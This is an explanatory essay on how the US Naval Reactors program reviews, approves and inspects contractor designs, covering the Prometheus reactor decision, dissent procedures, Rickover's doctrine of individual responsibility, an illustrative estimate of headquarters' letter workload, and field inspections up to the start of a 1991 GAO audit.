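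Bettis and Knolls, working as one team, had to choose how to cool the reactor and how to turn its heat into electricity. Water suits a submarine well but was not the obvious coolant here. The alternatives included a gas, a liquid metal such as lithium or sodium, and heat pipes, which are sealed tubes that carry heat by evaporating a fluid at one end and condensing it at the other. There were also several ways to make electricity. The bibliography of the Naval Reactors Prime Contractor Team's *Prometheus Project Reactor Module Final Report* has separate headings for Stirling engines, in which heating and cooling a gas moves a piston, and for thermoelectric devices, which produce a current directly from a temperature difference.

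The team chose a gas coolant and a Brayton engine, the kind of gas turbine found in a jet aircraft. The gas would pass through the reactor, pick up heat, and then directly spin a turbine connected to a generator. Engineers call this design "directly coupled" because, unlike in a submarine, there is no steam generator or second loop between the reactor and the turbine. The reactor would be a fast one, with nothing in it to slow the neutrons down.

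On 4 March 2005 the two laboratories sent headquarters their recommendation in a joint letter, whose title Bechtel Bettis gives as "Space Nuclear Power Plant Concept Selection, For NR Approval". The words "For NR Approval" marked it as a request for a decision. Other letters were only for information. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory's *Reactor Safety Planning for Prometheus Project, for Naval Reactors Information* listed the main safety documents that the laboratory intended to submit, with estimated dates, and asked for no decision.

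Headquarters replied 47 days later, on 20 April, with a letter in the name of the director, Admiral Kirkland Donald. The letter's title ended with "Approval Of". According to a public summary of *Space Nuclear Power* (Donald, 2005) from the program's alumni association, headquarters approved the gas-cooled reactor with the directly coupled Brayton engine "for further development". Only the association's members can read the full letter.

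One reason was that this concept was the simplest and had the fewest components to engineer. An inert gas is also easier to handle than a reactive liquid metal and causes less of the corrosion that could shorten the plant's life. A liquid metal can freeze, and in space it would have to be thawed by remote control. (Naval Reactors had met this problem before. Hewlett and Duncan mention that the sodium in General Electric's submarine plant would have frozen in the pipes without constant heating whenever the reactor was off.) Headquarters also expected the gas system to allow a wider choice of materials and to be easier to test on the ground because its components would run at lower temperatures.

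Some of the laboratory engineers disagreed and wanted heat pipes, because a reactor with many separate pipes could lose one and keep running on the rest. Headquarters received their view along with the majority's, as the rules require, and addressed it in its reply. The majority and headquarters worried about a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables all the pipes at once, so having many would not help. They also thought that nobody yet understood well enough how heat pipes perform and fail. Developing them would probably have taken longer than NASA's schedule allowed.

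That last objection was about time rather than safety, and so were parts of the case for gas, which the summary describes as the best balance of "performance, scalability, testability, and deliverability". Headquarters was managing the project as well as judging the design, much as it does for a submarine.

The approval settled the type of plant but left much of the design open. The laboratories' final report still compares different core shapes and arrangements with one or several turbines. The choice of gas also created new work, because in a directly coupled plant the same gas touches the hot nickel alloys in the turbine and the heat-resistant metals in the reactor core. It might carry impurities from one to the other and shorten the core's life. After the approval, Bettis built a rig to test this, running helium through a small furnace that held a nickel alloy and then through a second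 that held a core metal.

Bettis planned ten runs and finished three. In the first, a niobium sample gained 0.2 percent in weight, which might have meant that it was absorbing impurities from the nickel alloy. But the alloy had gained weight too, when it should only have been giving off impurities, so the engineers suspected a leak. In the second run a heating element burned out, the replacement furnace was wired wrongly, and then a connector melted. The letter reports all of this to the government's field office in Pittsburgh and advises that the rig needed more work before anyone relied on it.

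The public record includes the two titles, their dates and the outline of the reasoning, but not the tissue, the names of the people who concurred, or any questions Donald wrote on his pink copy. The decision was also unusual, and more dramatic than a letter about a valve would be, because the whole concept was at stake and the director answered in his own name.

The laboratories' work on Prometheus ended in September 2005, five months after the approval. Nobody built the reactor, so we don't know whether the majority was right about the gas or the minority about the heat pipes.

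## Who decides when engineers disagree, and who answers for an approved design?

The laboratory engineers who wanted heat pipes for the Prometheus spacecraft lost the argument, but headquarters received their reasons and had to answer them. Most disagreements in the program are resolved before that point. Engineers try to settle a dispute themselves, and if they can't, they take it to the lowest manager with authority over both sides.

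Inside Bettis, the head of the laboratory, called the general manager, sometimes decides. Suppose the engineer responsible for a valve wants a new alloy, and a colleague would rather keep the old one and replace the valves more often. If the general manager backs the new alloy, headquarters can still choose the old one, because the recommendation has to mention the rejected idea.

When headquarters engineers and their section heads can't settle a dispute, it goes to the director as a written dissent. According to NASA, he either decides or orders more review, such as a particular evaluation. In the case of the valve, he might ask Knolls to test the alloy again. NASA did not report how many dissents reached him in a year or how often the dissenters won. Those figures would be better evidence of how the procedure works than a description of it.

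In Rickover's time, as Duncan describes it, three people typically brought a problem to him. The technical engineer cared about why a part had failed, the project officer about the ship's schedule, and someone from the business section about the money. They had known each other for years and could usually agree on a course of action. They gave Rickover the alternatives and the consequences, and he decided, sometimes after loud arguments. He wanted technical recommendations kept free of schedules and budgets, which he called "political" matters, so an engineer did not have to soften an objection to an alloy because a submarine was late. Schedule or budget might still have to take priority, but he considered that choice his own.

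This only works if people are willing to object. Admiral Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision without hearing differing opinions, and managers were supposed to get a critical review of an issue even when nobody disagreed. Since 1996 Knolls had taught a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, partly to persuade managers to seek out minority views. More than 5,000 people in the program had taken it by 2003.

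The foreword to Duncan's book gives a harsher picture of Rickover's day. Its writer, a submarine officer who had helped Rickover since the 1940s, recalls that Rickover claimed to enjoy professional argument, but that anyone who didn't quickly learn who had the final say was likely to lose his job. This happened to industry executives as well as naval officers. Duncan writes that engineers with good technical grounds could change Rickover's mind, though it might take a long struggle. Both accounts may be right. Presumably some engineers kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

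The program expects a contractor to object to a letter of direction it thinks is technically wrong, even though the letter comes from its customer. NASA described no separate procedure for this, but the heads of the prime contractors talked privately with the director at least every two weeks and wrote to him as often, so they could raise an objection without going through the engineer who had written the direction. The director then decides again, and NASA mentions no appeal beyond him. By law he supervises the laboratories directly.

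### Why the safety section has no veto

Reactor Safety and Analysis is one of the 25 or so sections at headquarters. Its head has no valve, pump or ship to deliver, and so feels less pressure to trade safety against cost. The section calculates what would happen in severe accidents, to show that the design protects the public. It also keeps up with problems in civilian reactors and advises the other sections. But it cannot block a letter alone. If it refuses to concur and nobody can settle the matter, its head writes a dissent, as any other section head would, and the director may overrule it.

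The main argument for this arrangement is that if the safety section had a veto, everyone else could stop thinking about safety. An engineer proposing a new alloy for a valve might treat the section's signature as proof that the valve was safe. Without a veto, the author and every engineer who concurs have to be satisfied that the action is safe for the reactor, the ship, the crew and the public. The safety section also takes part while a decision is being made, rather than adding requirements afterwards. And the engineers who work on valves presumably know more about how they fail than a general safety office would.

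The safety committees at the laboratories comment on designs but do not approve them, for a similar reason. The general manager is personally responsible for the safety of the reactors and facilities in his charge. If a committee could reject a design, he would have to answer for decisions made by others. The head of Knolls told his staff that outside reviews did not reduce the responsibility of the people doing the work, probably because some of them were tempted to think otherwise.

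Two of Rickover's decisions support the idea that an office can deliver a product and still refuse to compromise its safety. Early in the program he decided that nobody would receive more radiation than the limits for civilians allowed, although heavy shielding made submarines harder to design. The Air Force, which was trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, accepted higher doses for the crew to save weight. In 1957 the chief of the Bureau of Ships proposed thinner shielding, and Rickover kept it as it was. He later told Congress, in the *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter but would expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

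The other decision was about a large civilian reactor in California, meant to test whether a water-cooled reactor could produce more fuel than it used. In January 1965, after Bettis reported that the idea might work, the Atomic Energy Commission and the state reached a general understanding on the project. That December, Rickover recommended dropping it because of anomalies in the fuel tests, and proposed running the experiment in the existing reactor at Shippingport instead.

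Both examples depend on Rickover's judgment, and that is the strongest argument for a safety veto. Any section can already hold up a letter by refusing to concur until the director hears the dispute, so a veto would only prevent him from overruling the safety section. The director is responsible for the schedule and the budget as well as for safety, so he is the person most likely to need stopping. Rickover warned the subcommittee that people who have put years into a project grow possessive about it and hope that things will work out despite the evidence. His remedy was for the person in charge to set an example by facing the facts, but he did not explain who would step in if that person failed to.

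When everyone is responsible for safety, nobody may connect the minor problems, and a veto alone would not fix that either. Duncan mentions a site that had a series of minor problems. Everyone knew about some of them, but neither the government's people on site nor the engineers in Washington had put them together. An investigation found a serious situation, caused by a manager who was having trouble handling the work. Someone has to consider safety as a whole, and by 2003 the head of the safety section had that job for reactor design.

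After studying all this, the NASA team still recommended stronger independent safety organizations for its own agency, with a larger role in safety-critical decisions. These recommendations were the NASA team's alone. The team also wanted NASA's engineering organizations to become more capable. At Naval Reactors, the engineer who approves a valve is supposed to be able to judge whether it is safe, and can write a dissent that goes to the top. An independent safety office has more to add where the engineers in charge lack that ability or that access, and leaving it without a veto there is a bigger risk.

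The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards give Naval Reactors some outside review by examining the safety of new naval plant designs. The Atomic Energy Commission set up the committee's predecessor in 1947 to give advice. Although the committee had no formal veto, Rickover and his staff prepared meticulously for its meetings because, in Duncan's view, nothing could have damaged them more than an adverse report. The committee accepted the naval reactors on condition that Naval Reactors remained responsible for training the operators. But the outside reviewers look at new plants, so they would not normally review a change such as a new alloy in an old valve.

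### Responsibility after approval

If headquarters approved the alloy and the valve cracked, Bettis could say that the government had agreed to it. Rickover rejected that defense. He held that responsibility belongs to an individual, who still has it after delegating it. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he wrote.

Rickover also told Congress that "shared responsibility really means that no one is responsible", which sounds like the opposite. He described a cartoon of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt politicians who ran New York around 1870, standing in a circle with each man pointing at his neighbor. He was objecting to splitting a job among officials, with one in charge of research, another of construction and a third of repairs, so that each could blame a failure on someone else's part. He wanted one person responsible for all of it. Others could be responsible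 too, but each would answer in full for their own work and decisions.

So if the valve cracks, the Bettis engineer answers for recommending the alloy, and the general manager for letting the recommendation go out. The cognizant engineer in Washington and the section head answer for approving it. The people who concurred answer for their own judgments, and the director answers for everything. None of them can use someone else's signature as an excuse. The program also expects engineers to treat the requirements they write and the problems they solve as theirs for the rest of their careers.

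The rule that an approval relieves no one of responsibility is clear enough about blame, but it is doubtful that people will behave accordingly. A person can know the rule and still become less careful once the approval arrives. In the early 1950s, Rickover's contractors knew that he held them responsible for the technical work, and they still treated his staff's suggestions as orders. The rule also leaves many people to blame. If everyone who signed is fully responsible, the only person who stands out is the director, and he can't have checked every alloy himself.

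The program therefore has rules meant to keep contractors thinking for themselves, though each is only partly effective. Under one rule, a field representative may tell a contractor what is wrong but not how to fix it. Duncan calls breaking this rule a "grave sin". Officers who tested nuclear submarine crews worked under similar limits. They could watch drills and ask questions, but could not operate equipment, give orders or answer the sailors' questions. The captain remained responsible for the ship and could stop any drill that was going badly.

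This works best when a written requirement already exists, because a weld either meets it or doesn't. It is harder to apply when there are several possible repairs. In 2003 a laboratory had to get the field office's approval for its planned response to an audit. A field office that wanted one repair could reject the others until the laboratory proposed it, without telling anyone what to do. Rickover's headquarters staff had done the same thing in the early 1950s. The representative was also supposed to make things happen, which must have made it tempting to hint at which repair would be approved.

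The rule against asking for headquarters' agreement in advance is also easy to get around, because Bettis engineers who have seen headquarters' answers to earlier letters can often guess what it wants. The two sides also keep talking after the letter arrives, so by the time headquarters approves the alloy, its own engineers may have suggested the heat treatment and the test temperature.

Rickover's complaint about early agreements with contractors concerned his authority more than the laboratories' independence. When agreement comes early, the laboratory stops making its own assessment, and the matter is settled before the director can choose.

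Headquarters sometimes helped design the reactors whose drawings it approved. In September 1953 its chief physicist, Alvin Radkowsky, proposed the basic arrangement of the Shippingport reactor core, in which a small "seed" of enriched fuel would keep the reaction going in a surrounding "blanket" of natural uranium. Westinghouse received the contract to design the reactor the following month, and in 1955 Rickover chose the material for the blanket's fuel. Hewlett and Duncan credit Radkowsky with several new design principles for water-cooled reactors.

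The station ran for about 25 years, so the arrangement did not ruin the design. But when an idea comes from headquarters in Washington, headquarters' approval is not an independent check. The laboratory has to provide one, which is why the program's insistence that contractors object to directions matters so much. If the laboratory only obeys, nobody independent checks the idea except, for a new plant, the outside safety reviewers.

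I would not go as far as Rickover and say that approval takes nothing away from the contractor's responsibility.

 The rules slow the loss down, and they work best when the people at the laboratory are good enough, and confident enough, to argue.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Rickover applied the same thinking to civilian power companies. He told President Carter that an organization set up by the companies, not the government, should enforce discipline in their plants. Each company would still need its own technical competence, because it could not hand its responsibility to the new body.

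### What the contract rewards

In 2003 the companies running the laboratories worked under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts that paid no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying a weak design through. But the contracts also gave them no financial reason to object to a direction they thought was wrong, since the government would pay for the work either way.

The company's wish to keep the contract could encourage objections or discourage them. A failed reactor would put the contract at risk, but so might a reputation for being difficult, and the laboratories had no other customer. Professional pride and the duty to object therefore had to provide much of the motivation that money provides elsewhere.

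Suppliers of major components usually had fixed prices and could keep whatever they saved on a part, so inspection mattered more at a foundry than at the Bettis laboratory. In the 1970s three private shipyard companies, Litton, Newport News and Electric Boat, submitted large claims to recover cost overruns on ships. Rickover alleged that some were fraudulent, and the government was still reviewing his allegations when he left. His auditors had to word their recommendations to private yards carefully, because a careless remark might relieve the company of its responsibility or help it claim more money later. Headquarters could direct a laboratory without starting an argument over who would pay, because the laboratory had a cost-plus contract, and this was a large advantage.

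### What depended on Rickover

The director settles any dispute that nobody else can, so the system depends heavily on who holds that job. Hyman Rickover held it for more than 30 years. Congress saved him from forced retirement in 1953, and from 1964 he had to be reappointed every two years. His allies in Congress also protected the office from the rest of the Navy. Duncan's interviewees described a "shield" that let them make technical decisions quickly and with little interference.

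The same protection made Rickover hard to remove. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, he got rid of each possible successor as soon as one emerged, became quicker to anger and less predictable every year, and ignored his own declining abilities. At the end of 1981, Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that Rickover, who was about to turn 82, would not be reappointed, for "actuarial" reasons. An office that sends its hardest questions to one person needs a way to replace that person, and this office had relied on the Navy continuing to tolerate him.

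Rickover doubted that the program would succeed without him constantly driving it. Duncan is more hopeful. He points out that Rickover had worked the same way, with good results, on a battleship and in the Navy's electrical section before he worked on reactors, which suggests that his methods would work elsewhere. But Rickover was in charge each time, so those successes don't show whether the methods would work without him.

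The years after 1982 are a better test. Rickover's successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, had commanded a nuclear submarine and spent two years at headquarters. He promised Congress that he would not lower the standards or change proven practices. Two years later nearly all of Rickover's senior staff were still there, and Duncan took this as a sign that the principles had survived his departure. But their staying doesn't show that the office could train and keep another generation without him.

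NASA's visit 21 years after his retirement is stronger evidence. The director still received a pink copy of every letter, engineers still had to concur or dissent in writing, and the contractors still reported to him directly. The 1982 executive order had put the director's powers and eight-year term into writing, so they no longer depended on one man's friends in Congress. An order can't guarantee that a director will read the pink copies carefully, listen to a dissent, or serve the full term, as Admiral Richardson's early departure in 2015 showed.

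Concentrating decisions in one office also risks keeping a wrong answer for a long time. Critics in the Navy and the Defense Department accused Rickover's office of blocking smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors because it had so much invested in pressurized water. Duncan replies that the office had studied the alternatives, had taken a liquid-metal reactor to sea, and had settled on a type that other navies and most civilian power stations also use. He was writing from inside the program, but the popularity of water-cooled reactors elsewhere lends some support to the office's choice. The office could also change its mind when the job changed, as it did in 2005, when Admiral Donald approved a gas-cooled reactor for a spacecraft.

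## How can about 300 engineers judge the work of thousands?

Headquarters engineers can judge so much work because they do very little of it themselves. When Bettis proposes a new alloy for a valve, its engineers have already tested the metal, calculated the stresses, answered their own reviewers and written down the options they rejected. The cognizant engineer in Washington only has to decide whether their reasons for choosing the alloy are good enough. That takes far less time than working out the answer, as long as the engineer knows enough about valves to notice what is missing.

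According to NASA, headquarters does not normally need to review every laboratory calculation in depth. When it wants such a review, it asks the other laboratory to do it. Knolls might rework the stress calculations for the Bettis valve, for example, and the engineer in Washington could then compare the two results without doing the calculations himself.

According to Hewlett and Duncan, Rickover and his staff could not reduce their methods to a formula. Rickover's former deputy, Wegner (1994), later tried in *The Rickover Way on Executing a Major Program*, listing 73 principles and noting that they have exceptions. He wrote them as advice rather than evidence, 15 years after leaving the job, but several help to explain how such a small office kept up with its contractors.

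One instruction to the director is to "pit one contractor against the other on technical issues" where possible. An engineer who listens to two expert teams argue about an alloy will probably find its weak points faster than by studying it alone. The argument is less useful if the teams share an employer, as Bettis and Knolls now do, and it won't help if both teams use a faulty calculation method that headquarters prescribed.

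Wegner also wanted to get rid of headquarters engineers who couldn't resist helping the contractor. He called them incurable "doers" and thought they kept weak contractors weak. They also use up the office's time, since an engineer who rewrites a laboratory's poor recommendation can expect the next one to be just as poor.

### Old answers and familiar designs

Technical requirements save time because one decision can be applied to many later letters. Wegner wrote that codifying experience would "conserve and extend the contributions of the best talent". Once a good metallurgist has decided which alloys suit the radioactive loop and how to test them, a less experienced engineer can check a recommendation against the specification. Headquarters had to write many of these requirements itself because, in Wegner's view, industry codes and military specifications generally did not fit a technology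 that was still developing.

The "Why?" documents matter when somebody wants to depart from a requirement, because the reason for it can be hard to guess. At Shippingport, radiation around the cooling system rose during the life of the first core, although the water was no more radioactive than before. Duncan explains that tiny particles of corroded metal had passed through the core, become radioactive and settled elsewhere in the system. An engineer who didn't know this might assume that a valve specification limited corrosion to make the valve last, and agree to relax the limit for a valve that was easy to replace. With the reason on file, the engineer can see the problem in minutes. Otherwise someone has to repeat the original work or refuse the change to be safe.

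A design that changes slowly leaves less to review, since the engineer can concentrate on what is different from the last ship. Wegner warned that there would always be pressure to put too many untried features into a program, and that resisting it would be unpopular. Large safety margins also make review easier. NASA noted that naval reactors combine them with long response times, so a failure is unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. If the stress in a valve is far below what the metal can bear, a fairly rough check will show that it is safe. A lighter valve designed close to the limit would need a much more exact check. Some of the ease of review therefore comes from making reactors heavier and more expensive, which was part of what Rickover's critics objected to when they asked for smaller and cheaper ones.

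The office also reviews much the same product every time, from the same 30 to 35 critical suppliers. An engineer who has dealt with one foundry for 20 years knows which of its castings tend to have problems. NASA thought the suppliers' long experience with the program contributed a good deal to the quality of the parts.

### Choosing and keeping the reviewers

This depends on engineers who can tell a good reason from a bad one. Candidates for headquarters have to meet standards for technical courses and grades. Three senior people interview each candidate, and then the director does. Most of the technical and financial staff start as naval officers and commit to five years. The program then assesses them and lets the best choose between staying as officers and becoming civil servants.

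New engineers take a basic course on reactors, spend six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, and then take more classes in Washington. The training is meant to give everyone the same understanding of nuclear engineering as the program practices it, so that a materials specialist and a fluid systems engineer can follow each other's objections. Everyone in management has technical training, including the head of public communications.

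The director's interview may add little to the selection of engineers. The foreword to Duncan's book describes Rickover's interviews with young officers who wanted nuclear training, most of them future operators rather than headquarters engineers. Those interviews were famous for verbal abuse and seldom touched on nuclear engineering. Staff had already screened the candidates, and according to the foreword, the ones Rickover rejected were as good as those he took. If so, the quality of those chosen came mostly from the earlier screening. The interview may still have shown new recruits who was in charge.

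Wegner advised recruiting at entry level, because the program could not expect to find outstanding people outside it for middle or senior posts. He also wanted freedom from the ordinary civil service rules and was willing to pay "top dollar". But an office that trains its own experts can't expand quickly. If the number of letters doubles this year, the office will need several years to train enough people to answer them.

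Experienced engineers remember what happened last time. When Shippingport started up with a new kind of core in August 1977, Rickover brought three people from Washington. Jack Grigg had been with him at the first startup in 1957. James Vaughan had joined headquarters that year. Harry Raab, the chief physicist, had started at Bettis in 1951 and moved to Washington in 1972. Rickover presumably picked some of his most experienced people, so they weren't typical. But an engineer with colleagues like these is unlikely to approve an idea that failed in 1960 without being told that it failed. Engineers who expect to stay also know that if they approve a valve, they will have to deal with it when it is 20 years old.

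### Forty people reporting to one director

Rickover ridiculed organization charts because he believed they almost always came to dominate, until the work existed to support the organization. But his own organization had a clear pattern. Some sections handled components such as valves and pumps, and others handled whole systems such as the electrical plant, so a leaking valve concerned several sections as well as the ship's project officer.

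The overlap is deliberate, because each section sees a different problem. The valve section asks whether the new alloy will seal, and the fluid systems section asks whether the valve will still close quickly enough to protect the rest of the loop. The project officer asks what the change will do to a ship that is already in the yard. The overlap also makes some other departments unnecessary. For example, headquarters has no systems engineering group to make sure the parts of a plant work together. NASA noticed that one of the three heads of fluid systems sections had become the systems engineer for each design, without the title.

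Overlap takes time because several engineers have to read every letter. It could also blur who is in charge, and Wegner wanted duties defined clearly. Assigning each reply a single author helps.

About 40 people report directly to the director, including the 25 section heads and the heads of the field offices and the prime contractors. Management textbooks long taught that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks, a rule the British consultant Lyndall Urwick did much to spread. The reasoning is that a manager has to keep track of how subordinates deal with each other as well as with the boss. Six people make 15 pairs, while 25 make 300 and 40 make 780. The rule was meant for organizations like Naval Reactors, which makes its sections overlap on purpose.

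The director can manage 25 section heads because the sections settle most things between themselves. He doesn't have to watch all 300 pairs of section heads if people who can't agree must write a dissent and bring it to him. Within the sections, the rule roughly holds. With 300 engineers in 25 sections, the average section has 12, so a section head with two group heads would leave each group head with four or five engineers.

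A layer of deputies would shorten the director's list, but it would also separate him from the engineers, and he would hear about the alloy third-hand. Instead, he gets information from several sources. The heads of the field offices, their technical assistants and the general managers of the prime contractors write to him every two weeks. Many of the managers one level down write every four weeks. Each writer also has to discuss the letter with the headquarters engineers concerned, so the director and the section get the same account.

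The captains of the fleet's 77 nuclear-powered ships alone send the office more than 300 quarterly letters a year to read. Wegner advised reading all outgoing technical correspondence and none of the incoming. A recommendation may come with pages of analysis, but the reply is shorter and commits the office.

Rickover's daily count of unanswered letters also took the place of some supervision. He could see which section was falling behind without asking the section heads. But the count measured only speed, so a section could improve its figures by thinking less about each letter.

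### An estimate of the workload

NASA reported no yearly count of technical letters. The nearest figure it gave is for incident reports, which headquarters engineers also had to review. Congressional auditors found in 1991 that the program's nine land-based reactors had produced 12,000 of these reports since they began operating, or roughly 300 a year counting from 1953.

The estimate below is therefore only an illustration. The number of engineers is real, and the rest are assumptions.

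| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters engineers, all handling letters | 300 | NASA's count for 2003; that all of them handle letters is assumed |
| Working year | 2,000 hours | Assumed |
| Share of the year available for letters | Half | Assumed; the rest goes on calls, audits, ships and requirements |
| Letters needing a reply | 10,000 a year | Assumed |
| Author's time for each reply | 16 hours | Assumed |
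| Other engineers who must concur | 4 | Assumed |
| Time for each concurrence | 2 hours | Assumed |

On these figures, an engineer writes 33 replies a year, or one every week and a half, and concurs in 133 written by others. The replies take about 533 hours and the concurrences about 267, for a total of 800 of the 1,000 hours available, or 80 percent. Each letter takes headquarters 24 hours of work.

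The pink copies offer a rough check on the figure of 10,000 letters a year. At that rate the director would get 40 pinks every working day. If each took two minutes to read, which is another assumption, he would need 80 minutes a day. With 30,000 letters he would need four hours, so if the directors did read every pink, the true number can't be many times higher than 10,000.

The estimate also shows how much less time checking takes than designing. At least 2,750 of the laboratories' 5,500 employees were scientists and engineers. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 5.5 million hours, or 550 for every letter. Headquarters would need 550,000 hours a year to repeat a tenth of that work, but its engineers have only 300,000.

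Three obvious things could use up the office's 60,000 spare hours. The first is a 25 percent increase in letters, or 2,500 more a year.

Inexperience uses up the office's spare time more slowly. If new engineers took 50 percent longer on every task, half the office would have to be new before the spare time ran out. If everyone left after five years and took two years to learn the job, 40 percent of the engineers would be new at any time, and the office would be using 96 percent of its time.

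Unfamiliar work overloads the system first. Suppose a letter about something unfamiliar takes five times as long as an ordinary one, because there is no specification to check it against and the engineer has to keep asking the laboratory for more tests. Then 625 such letters among the 10,000, about 6 percent, would use up all the spare time.

A factor of five may be too low for a big change. Shippingport's thorium core started up in 1977, nearly 12 years after Rickover suggested the experiment, even though the plant already existed and the same company operated it. The safety analysis that headquarters and Bettis wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission filled ten volumes, partly because Rickover had chosen to follow the procedure for civilian plants.

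Novel questions also go to fewer people. Suppose only 50 of the 300 engineers can judge them. Those 50 could handle about 400 letters on novel questions a year if they gave all their ordinary letters to colleagues, but only about 80 if they kept their usual share.

The estimate counts only hours, so it understates the harm from inexperience. An engineer who couldn't see what was wrong with an alloy might have approved it faster than an expert would. His section would then have had fewer unanswered letters and appeared to be doing well in Rickover's morning summary.

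### Queues, long hours and a few experts

Contractors would face long waits for answers well before the office's time was fully used. Suppose that letters arrive at random and an engineer divides the available time evenly among those on the desk. The average time to finish one is then *W* / (1 − *u*), where *W* is the time it would take with nothing else to do and *u* is the share of the available time already in use. A letter that needs sixteen hours of work, at four hours a day, has a *W* of four working days. The reply takes an average of 20 working days when 80 percent of the time is in use, 40 at 90 percent, and 80 at 95 percent. Waiting for other people to concur adds to these times.

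The easiest way to shorten the queue is to work longer. Wegner told directors to be willing to work 80 hours a week with no vacations, and said the staff would not work harder or longer than the boss. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, most of Rickover's punishments amounted to unpaid overtime. In the estimate, going from a 40-hour week to a 60-hour week doubles the time for letters, because the other duties take no longer. So 300 engineers working 60 hours a week are equivalent to 450 working 40. Overtime may explain some of what looks like clever organization in Rickover's day. NASA gave no working hours for 2003, and nobody has measured how many mistakes tired reviewers missed.

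The program also relies on a small number of specialists. By 2003 it had named experts in 27 processes, from brazing to software control, to advise everyone else. They worked at the laboratories and other contractors, so headquarters depended partly on the contractors' own people to know whether a weld or a casting was sound. Wegner had also advised the director to protect this talent from parent companies that wanted to move people elsewhere and from other contractors in the program that wanted to hire them.

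One laboratory was planning to videotape lectures by senior experts who were close to retirement. A recording can preserve what a welding expert thought was worth explaining, but someone would still need the expertise to answer a letter about an alloy that nobody has tried.

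## How does headquarters check the work, and does the record show that approval made it safer?

Headquarters approves a contractor's design, but a ship with perfect paperwork can still get a bad valve if someone buys the wrong metal or welds it badly. The Navy found a mistake of this kind on its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, before it left the dock.

### The wrong pipe

In September 1954, a steam pipe an inch and a half wide burst on the Nautilus during routine tests. The specification called for seamless pipe, which has no joint running along its length. TIME's *Armed Forces* reported soon afterwards that the shipyard, Electric Boat, had mixed seamless and welded pipe in its warehouses and put some of each into the ship. The welded pipe burst at a pressure that seamless pipe would have withstood. Electric Boat had made the same mistake in the Seawolf, which it was still building.

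Nobody could tell whether a pipe was seamless without destroying it, according to Henry Nardone, who worked on the submarine's construction and is quoted on a U.S. Navy history site. Workers therefore replaced all the engine-room piping with new seamless pipe, which took weeks. The acting chief of the Bureau of Ships expected a delay of at least three months, according to an *Evening Star* story reprinted on the submarine blog theleansubmariner (2024). The reactor first ran on 30 December, according to Hewlett and Duncan, and sea trials began in January.

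The specification was right, so a longer review in Washington would not have helped. Whatever inspection the shipyard did had also missed the welded pipe. Pressure tests exposed the mistake while the ship was tied up and before the reactor had run. Replacing all the piping, instead of only the lengths that looked doubtful, was typical of Rickover. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, he would tear out finished work on the mere suspicion of a fault.

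Manufacturers' certificates aren't enough, because they can be wrong. In October 1962 Rickover told a meeting of metals engineers about a fitting intended for a submarine's seawater pipes. The manufacturer had certified it as nickel-copper alloy and etched that on the metal, but it was stainless steel, which seawater could have corroded. He also described a steam system for a nuclear plant with 99 welds. The manufacturer said it had X-rayed the welds and that they met the specification. When investigators X-rayed them properly, only 10 percent met the standard, 35 percent had defects beyond what it allowed, and the rest were too rough on the outside to judge.

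The 99 welds were on the steam side of a nuclear plant, and Duncan does not say whether the fitting would have gone near a reactor. He doesn't accuse either manufacturer of lying. Rickover blamed poor workmanship and managers who treated specifications as goals, sometimes changing them without telling the customer. An honest mistake on a certificate is as dangerous as a forgery to someone installing the part, so headquarters needs its own people to inspect the metal.

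### Who looks, and how often

Field offices do most of the checking. Their staff watch work at shipyards and training sites, including inside the propulsion plant, usually unannounced and on any of the three daily shifts. According to NASA, most of these monitors are naval officers who worked on nuclear plants as enlisted sailors. They can stop an unsafe operation. For less urgent problems, they write a deficiency report and the manager in charge has to propose a correction. They don't tell the manager how to fix the problem, because that would take over his responsibility.

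The General Accounting Office (GAO 1991), which audits federal programs for Congress, described how field office staff at Knolls inspected reactors around 1990. They visited two training reactors each week and watched each for three hours. Once a quarter they watched a reactor for 36 hours without a break. They gave half a day's notice if they wanted to see documents. A manager had a week to answer a deficiency report.

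The Defense Department's contract agency provides the inspectors at suppliers, but Naval Reactors picks each one and gives them their technical instructions through a field office. One of the field offices also audits how well they do the job.

About 20 senior people from headquarters evaluate each nuclear shipyard and training site every two years, and the director presents the findings himself. The people who own a requirement, usually a senior manager and the cognizant engineer, are expected to join the audit team that checks it. An inspector with a checklist can see that a welder skipped a step, but the engineer who wrote the procedure can also see why, and may learn that the step is impossible with a pipe in the way. However, the engineer is partly judging his or her own requirement, and may find it easier to blame the welder.

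Before the team arrives, the site must write an assessment of its own weaknesses, and the field office writes another. Headquarters compares both with its own team's findings and marks the site down for any problem the site failed to report, so a manager does better to report a bad weld than to hope nobody notices it. At Bettis's site in Idaho, this kind of checking found 199 radiological deficiencies in one month of 1989. Virtually all were minor, and the site's records showed that staff had corrected every one.

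Once a year, a board of four to seven examiners spends two or three days aboard each ship, sets written examinations for the whole engineering department, and watches the crew respond to simulated accidents. The board reports to the ship's commanders and to Naval Reactors at the same time.

Crews and site staff also have to report their own problems. Any departure from normal operation, even a blown fuse, can lead to an incident report that headquarters engineers review and that goes to the director. For more serious incidents, the ship's captain has to write to the director personally. Soon after an incident, the people involved meet to establish the facts without assigning blame. Instructors teach future captains about releases of radioactivity measured in megacuries and then about others measured in picocuries, a million million million times smaller, so that they will worry about the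 small releases and prevent the large ones.

Rickover's representatives in shipyards and factories also wrote him weekly reports that nobody else saw, and people there called the representatives "Rickover's spies". A shipyard manager could not keep bad news from Washington if the representative knew it. Presumably this made some managers careful about what they said in front of the representative.

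### What the auditors found

GAO's review is the most thorough outside look at this system. Mike Synar, a House subcommittee chairman, requested it in August 1989 after allegations that Knolls employees had received too much radiation and that the reactors were unsafe. GAO (1980) had already examined 17 allegations by two former instructors about the training reactor at Windsor, Connecticut. The auditors worked on the new review from January 1990 to February 1991. They wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees, inviting anyone with information to contact an office in Albany outside working hours. A nuclear engineer on the team reviewed the reactor designs, and a safety specialist took air samples for asbestos.

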